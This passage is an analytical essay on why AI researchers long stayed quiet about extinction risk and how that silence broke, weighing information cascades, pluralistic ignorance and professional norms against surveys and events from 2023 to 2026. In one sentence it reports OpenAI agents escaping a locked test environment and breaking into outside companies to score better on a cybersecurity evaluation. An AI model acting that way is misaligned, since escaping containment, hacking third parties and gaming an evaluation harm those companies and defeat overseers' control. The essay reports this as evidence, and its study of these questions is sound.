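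Grace thinks the London survey has the weaker method, partly because only 4% of those invited ended up in its results. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations and analysed 4,260 responses, which is 4.3%. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Both surveys could be unrepresentative, and nobody can say with confidence which way they are skewed.

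Both results can be accurate. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI is certain to spread misinformation, 60% likely to put many people out of work and 5% likely to cause extinction. She would name misinformation if asked for one worry, because it is already happening, but would still put the probability of extinction at 5%. If every researcher thought as she does, the London team would find nobody whose greatest worry was extinction, and AI Impacts would find a median estimate of 5%.

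A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. So a researcher who gives 5% and still names misinformation either ranks worries by something other than expected deaths, such as how soon the harm will come or how much they can do about it, or doesn't take the 5% entirely seriously. The surveys can't show which, but in both cases the researcher might see no reason to warn the public, and so would have no warning to hold back.

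Many researchers in the other surveys were also both optimistic and afraid of disaster. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the NLP researchers, 23% expected their field to do good on balance and also thought a catastrophe plausible. Such researchers could speak cheerfully about AI in public without hiding anything, but listeners might wrongly infer that they saw no serious danger.

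How worried experts seem depends on the survey question. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. They may, without expecting a catastrophe themselves, think researchers have a duty to consider one, just as engineers have a duty to consider whether a bridge could fall.

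The experts who knew least about AI safety tended to be the least concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. If so, many silent researchers had hardly formed a view, so they were neither hiding their own nor copying someone else's. But the link between concern and knowledge was weak for some questions, and concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

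Field tested the effect of arguments by giving each expert a short passage to read. Some read a case for taking AI risk seriously, and others read a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Their opinions barely moved, and the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance. One might have expected a larger change if researchers were calm only because they did not know the arguments, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

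### The case that there was little to hide

Bensinger thought that researchers were too nervous to voice their alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues also think public debate about AI misrepresents researchers, but in almost the opposite way. They say a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate with extreme promises and threats, while the public hears little from the many researchers with more ordinary concerns. They argue that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology". By this they mean that researchers worry mainly about what people and companies will do with AI, and not about a superintelligent system escaping control. One respondent worried mainly about how people would use far less capable systems, and not about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

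On this view, calling researchers silent is misleading. They had many worries, and extinction was seldom near the top of the list. Most would not have warned the public about it because they thought it very unlikely and had other concerns to discuss, though a few might have been hiding their fear.

O'Donovan and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. Researchers who see their systems fail every day may hesitate to make dramatic predictions, hopeful or frightening, because they are cautious about the evidence rather than afraid of their colleagues.

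Researchers' views about the technology make it more believable that those who seemed calm were sincere. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, only 27% thought that existing methods of machine learning could produce it. Someone who believes that the dangerous technology would require a breakthrough nobody has made has an honest reason not to warn about it, even if that belief is wrong.

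Some people have also sincerely dismissed AI risk for a long time. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, partly because opinion seemed so divided. Some people worried that superintelligent AI might arrive within decades, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

The main weakness of this case is its timing. The London team surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024, after the silence had ended, and asked only for their greatest worry. The survey closest to the silent years is the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, in which a large minority, 36%, thought a catastrophe plausible. If the respondents were typical of the 6,323 active researchers, that comes to nearly 2,300 people. Even if only one in ten of them thought a public warning was justified, that would be more than 200 people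 in a single branch of AI.

A sincere lack of worry can therefore explain why most of the field said nothing, but not why so few of the worried minority spoke. Norms and the personal consequences of speaking could explain that even if most researchers weren't secretly afraid. Pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense could not, because the worried researchers were a minority. They might still have underestimated their numbers, but the NLP predictions give no sign that the field as a whole did.

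### The measurement nobody has made

To choose between the explanations with any confidence, someone would have to ask the same researchers about their beliefs, their colleagues' beliefs and the penalty they expect for speaking. Four questions would cover most of it:

1. How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how likely would it have to be to justify a public warning from you?
2. What probability would you give if you knew nothing about your colleagues' views or behaviour?
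3. What share of your colleagues do you think would say that a public warning is justified?
4. What do you think would happen to you professionally if you gave one?

If a silent researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the threshold for a warning at 10%, a cascade can't explain their silence. If they think 15% of their colleagues would favour a warning when 60% actually would, their answers fit pluralistic ignorance. If they correctly say 60% but expect to lose their chance of a permanent job by speaking up, their answers fit a norm or private cost. A researcher with the same threshold who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% is not suppressing a warning. Their answer to the second question would then show whether they reached that estimate independently or, like Carol, inferred it from others' silence.

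Separate surveys can't be combined to get the same result. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they thought an extinction-level outcome was, and Michael and colleagues measured how well NLP researchers predicted one another's views, but the two teams asked different people different questions. Neither team asked what harm respondents expected to suffer for speaking publicly.

People might also answer the second question inaccurately, because they may not know how much their colleagues have influenced them. An experiment could reduce this problem. Before asking for a probability, the surveyors could truthfully tell half the respondents how many of their colleagues had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If a cascade had kept researchers calm, this information should make those respondents more worried on average. If they had already made up their minds, or already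 knew what their colleagues thought, it should make little difference.

It is too late to do any of this for the years of silence, because researchers who answer today have heard years of public argument about extinction and may not remember accurately what they believed in 2015 or why they kept quiet. But the 2022 survey asked the same 327 people for their own views and their predictions of their colleagues' views. Their individual answers could show whether those who thought a catastrophe plausible also thought that few of their colleagues agreed.

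## How the silence broke, and which account expected it

We can't go back and survey the researchers of 2015, but how their silence ended is also evidence of what caused it. Silence caused by a cascade, by a shared mistake about what colleagues thought, or by a professional norm should end differently in each case.

### What should end each kind of silence

An information cascade is easy to break. Dan and everyone after him know that the silence they see rests only on Ann's and Bob's evidence, so new public evidence carries as much weight after a thousand people have stayed silent as after two. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if one more public signal, no better than each person's own, could make the next person's choice depend on their own evidence again.

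In the running example, even weaker evidence would be enough to break the silence. After two silences, an alarmed researcher puts the risk at 43%. A public report that points the right way 57% of the time, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.31, would bring that back to 50%. If the report is slightly more reliable than that, alarmed researchers start to speak. If the risk is real, the field then has a 62% chance of tipping into a cascade of speaking and a 38% chance of going quiet again.

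Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a cascade can break without any new evidence if people think the right answer may have changed. Someone who knows only that Ann and Bob were silent puts the chance that the technology is dangerous at about 25%. Suppose they also think there is a 7% chance that newly released systems have made a harmless technology dangerous. Their estimate rises to 30%, just high enough for an alarming signal to bring it back to even odds.

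This fragility counts against the cascade explanation. During the quiet years, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players (2016) and OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays (2020). Either event could have given researchers a 7% suspicion that something had changed. A defender can reply that progress isn't the same as danger, and that both systems had obvious limits, which may have reassured researchers. Still, the more public news a silence survives, the less it looks like a cascade. Silence enforced by disapproval should withstand such news much better. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that uniform behaviour is far harder to disturb in models where people punish deviants or dislike standing out.

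Pluralistic ignorance should end when people learn what their colleagues really think, even if they learn nothing new about AI. Researchers had that chance when AI Impacts published its 2016 and 2022 surveys. The results should also have threatened a cascade on silence. In the binary model, people in such a cascade would answer 43% if their own signal was alarming and 12% if it was reassuring, so the share giving each answer would show which way most of the evidence pointed. But researchers did not start speaking out in large numbers after either survey. Perhaps few of them read the results, or they distrusted a survey that most of those invited had ignored. A norm, though, could survive even if everyone read and believed the results.

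A norm of silence should weaken when the penalties for breaking it fall, or when people who are hard to punish break it and suffer no harm. Eminent, retired and recently resigned researchers should therefore speak first, followed by more vulnerable colleagues.

### Thresholds and hidden preferences

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person starts rioting, which brings in the second, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot and nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a violent mob in one case and a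 lone troublemaker in the other.

If researchers had thresholds for warning the public, the size of an outburst would be poor evidence of the size of its cause. If only one researcher had spoken, an event that lowered a single colleague's threshold from 2 to 1 could lead everyone to speak. Granovetter's model doesn't explain where the thresholds come from. A researcher might wait for ten colleagues because ten warnings would be convincing evidence, or because ten people are harder to punish than one.

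The economist Timur Kuran chose the second kind of reason. In his theory of preference falsification, people who dislike a regime publicly support it because opposition is dangerous. Their thresholds for protest fall as their private dislike grows or the danger shrinks. Because outsiders can't see these thresholds, a society can look calm when one more defection would start an upheaval. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. His explanation requires widespread hidden discontent. The survey answers that Bensinger cited could be evidence of the same among AI researchers, but only if those researchers wanted to warn the public and held back.

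Kuran also noted that after a revolution, people who had been content with the old regime have reason to claim they always opposed it. Researchers who said in 2026 that they had been worried for years may have exaggerated too, since alarm had become respectable by then. What they said privately before then is better evidence.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Six episodes stand out. Several of them combined causes that the competing explanations would need to keep apart.

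| Episode | New evidence about the risk | Opinions revealed | Lower cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | an expert's revised forecast | his own | yes, for him |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | none in the text | those of hundreds of signatories | yes, through numbers |
| OpenAI resignations, May 2024 | mostly about the company | those of people leaving | partly |
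| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | almost none | his own | no clear change |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | a serious incident, disclosed a week earlier | those of over 1,100 employees | yes, executives signed |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | little | those of many colleagues | yes, senior staff agreed |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risk. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton had also stopped believing that general AI was decades away. His departure fits every account. An eminent expert's change of mind is the sort of public evidence that breaks a cascade. Hinton was also well placed to defy a norm, because he was famous, in his seventies and had no employer to offend. And anyone who had thought that no serious colleague was worried now knew of one.

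The statement that followed later that month is more informative. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published one sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contained no data or argument, so the new information was who had signed. That information should end pluralistic ignorance. It should also weaken a norm against voicing concern, because it is hard to treat a view as cranky when the leaders of the field have endorsed it. The cascade explanation fits the statement only if readers took the signatures as signs of evidence they had not seen, or if ChatGPT, released six months earlier, had already broken the cascade.

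In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling future AI, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement was first-hand evidence about how OpenAI was run, but it added little on whether advanced AI would be dangerous. The "right to warn" letter appeared within weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, as one would expect if those promises had kept people quiet.

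Mrinank Sharma's resignation is a useful case because little came of it. Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, and Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called his letter "painfully devoid of specifics". According to the extracts in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. None of the explanations would predict much effect from the letter, because it contained one person's opinion but no new evidence about AI, and it didn't change the penalties for speaking.

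New evidence did arrive on July 21, when OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after the disclosure. Some signatories gave reasons that fit either a broken cascade or simply a change of mind. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that recent progress had been "a shock" even after he had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities.

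Signing was also fairly safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that OpenAI's corporate account shared the letter and appeared to endorse it, and that the name of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared on it after publication. Amodei may have waited to avoid pressuring his staff. The request was mild too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter did not ask any company to slow down yet.

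The signature count is a small piece of evidence about how the letter spread. The letter had passed 1,200 signatures by the day after publication and had a little over 1,300 in September, so most signatories did not wait weeks to see whether others got into trouble, although the organisers may have shown them names in private. Employees do seem to have thought about what their colleagues believed. An earlier letter about military AI, from staff at Google and OpenAI, accused the US government of trying to divide the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes that letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

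### Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training AI models, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. He also directly alleged preference falsification. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private.

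Current employees then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that a company's more senior employees tend to be more worried. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", in which each person who admits a hidden view makes it easier for the next to do so. In paddo's view, the post spread because colleagues confirmed it, whereas people inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations.

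Coxon's posts contained little new evidence about AI. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what racing would lead to. This makes the episode look more like a revelation of opinion than a broken cascade.

But researchers at the AI companies probably learned little about one another. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which a researcher who had recently left one of these companies described extinction as a common topic at Silicon Valley parties, and said a newcomer would discover within hours that many people were worried. If so, the replies corrected the public's impression of AI researchers, but insiders already knew. Pluralistic ignorance could still have existed elsewhere in the field, among academics who never went to those parties.

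Some of the people who replied had already spoken publicly. Marks had signed the July letter, and Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, points out that Hubinger's figure was close to one from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which researchers gave a median of 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's statement was striking much more for his job and his bluntness than for the number.

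The evidence on penalties for speaking out is mixed. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Zeteo collected posts from others who spoke up that week, including one in which Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind mentioned getting "into (more) trouble". But on 13 September Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so an Anthropic employee had little reason to expect to lose their job for saying the same.

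The replies may not have been a chain reaction. A *Wall Street Journal* story about Coxon appeared 18 minutes before his first post, and paddo reports that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon had told safety advocates in advance and asked them to spread the word. That would be ordinary publicity, and Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere. But if people agreed beforehand to speak together, seeing others speak did not push them past their thresholds. Testing for a chain reaction would require knowing which employees spoke only after seeing Hubinger's reply, and whether they would have kept quiet without it.

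### Whether progress in AI changed researchers' minds

A simpler explanation is that AI became more powerful and researchers became more frightened of it. ChatGPT appeared six months before the 2023 statement, and OpenAI disclosed the break-ins a week before the July letter. Axios reports that in the year before Coxon resigned, AI got much better at working autonomously, hacking and speeding up AI research. Researchers who saw this could have changed their minds without learning anything about what their colleagues thought.

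The surveys offer a partial check for 2023. Public talk about AI risk grew enormously, but AI Impacts found that respondents' median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in October 2023, after Hinton's departure and the extinction-risk statement, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Respondents had clearly noticed the progress in AI, since the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier between the last two surveys.

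That also counts somewhat against the cascade explanation. When a cascade on silence breaks, private belief in the risk should rise along with public speech. In the running example, one public alarming signal of ordinary strength would raise even a reassured researcher's belief from 12% to 25%. A flat median fits better with people who already held their views and became more willing to express them. The flat median is far from proof of this, since each survey reached different people, the field was growing quickly, and 5% is a round number that could hide real movement. The few who spoke may also have changed their minds even if the typical researcher did not.

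No comparable check exists for 2026, and some insiders described a real change of mind. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Taken at face value, this was a new worry rather than one he had long hidden. Researchers could separate the effect of AI progress from that of penalties for speaking out by comparing people who saw the same systems at the same time but had different amounts to lose, such as professors just before and just after they got permanent posts. If progress alone had mattered, both groups should have become outspoken at about the same rate.

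### Using cascades to explain the alarm

Lichtenberg, writing in *Fortune*, used the theory to explain why so many people suddenly took up Coxon's warning, rather than the earlier silence. Part of his explanation is the availability cascade, a term from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Kuran and Sunstein thought that people join in partly because they take others' statements as evidence and partly because they want approval. True claims can spread this way too, so a warning's popularity doesn't show whether it is true.

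This is a reasonable account of how an idea spreads through the public, but the numbers Lichtenberg cites are weak evidence of a cascade, because people can see a post without believing it. By paddo's count on 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts, or about one repost for every thousand views. An information cascade also requires people to set aside private evidence, and most of those readers had none about superintelligence. Lichtenberg also offers another cause, that the public had already turned against the industry. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them.

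If the researchers' silence and the public's alarm were both cascades, it is hard to see what outcome the model would not explain. Something must have broken the silence, but the field has news every week, so anyone looking back can find a suitable trigger.

The model was never meant to predict which way a group would go, so allowing both outcomes is not a defect. But it can still be wrong about other things, such as whether people's private estimates follow what they see others do. It also makes the testable prediction that separate groups with similar evidence should often settle on different behaviour, because early accidents decide the outcome. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people downloaded songs from several independent online music markets. Listeners could see what earlier visitors to their own market had chosen, and the songs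 that became popular often differed between markets.

The cascade account predicts that AI research communities with little contact should have differed widely in how much they said about extinction, in ways their evidence could not explain. One such contrast existed through the 2010s, when people on LessWrong discussed extinction constantly while most machine-learning researchers hardly mentioned it, although both could read the same papers. But many people joined LessWrong because they were already worried, so the difference may reflect who joined rather than members copying one another. A fairer test would compare laboratories or national research communities that recruited similar people but happened to have different early leaders.
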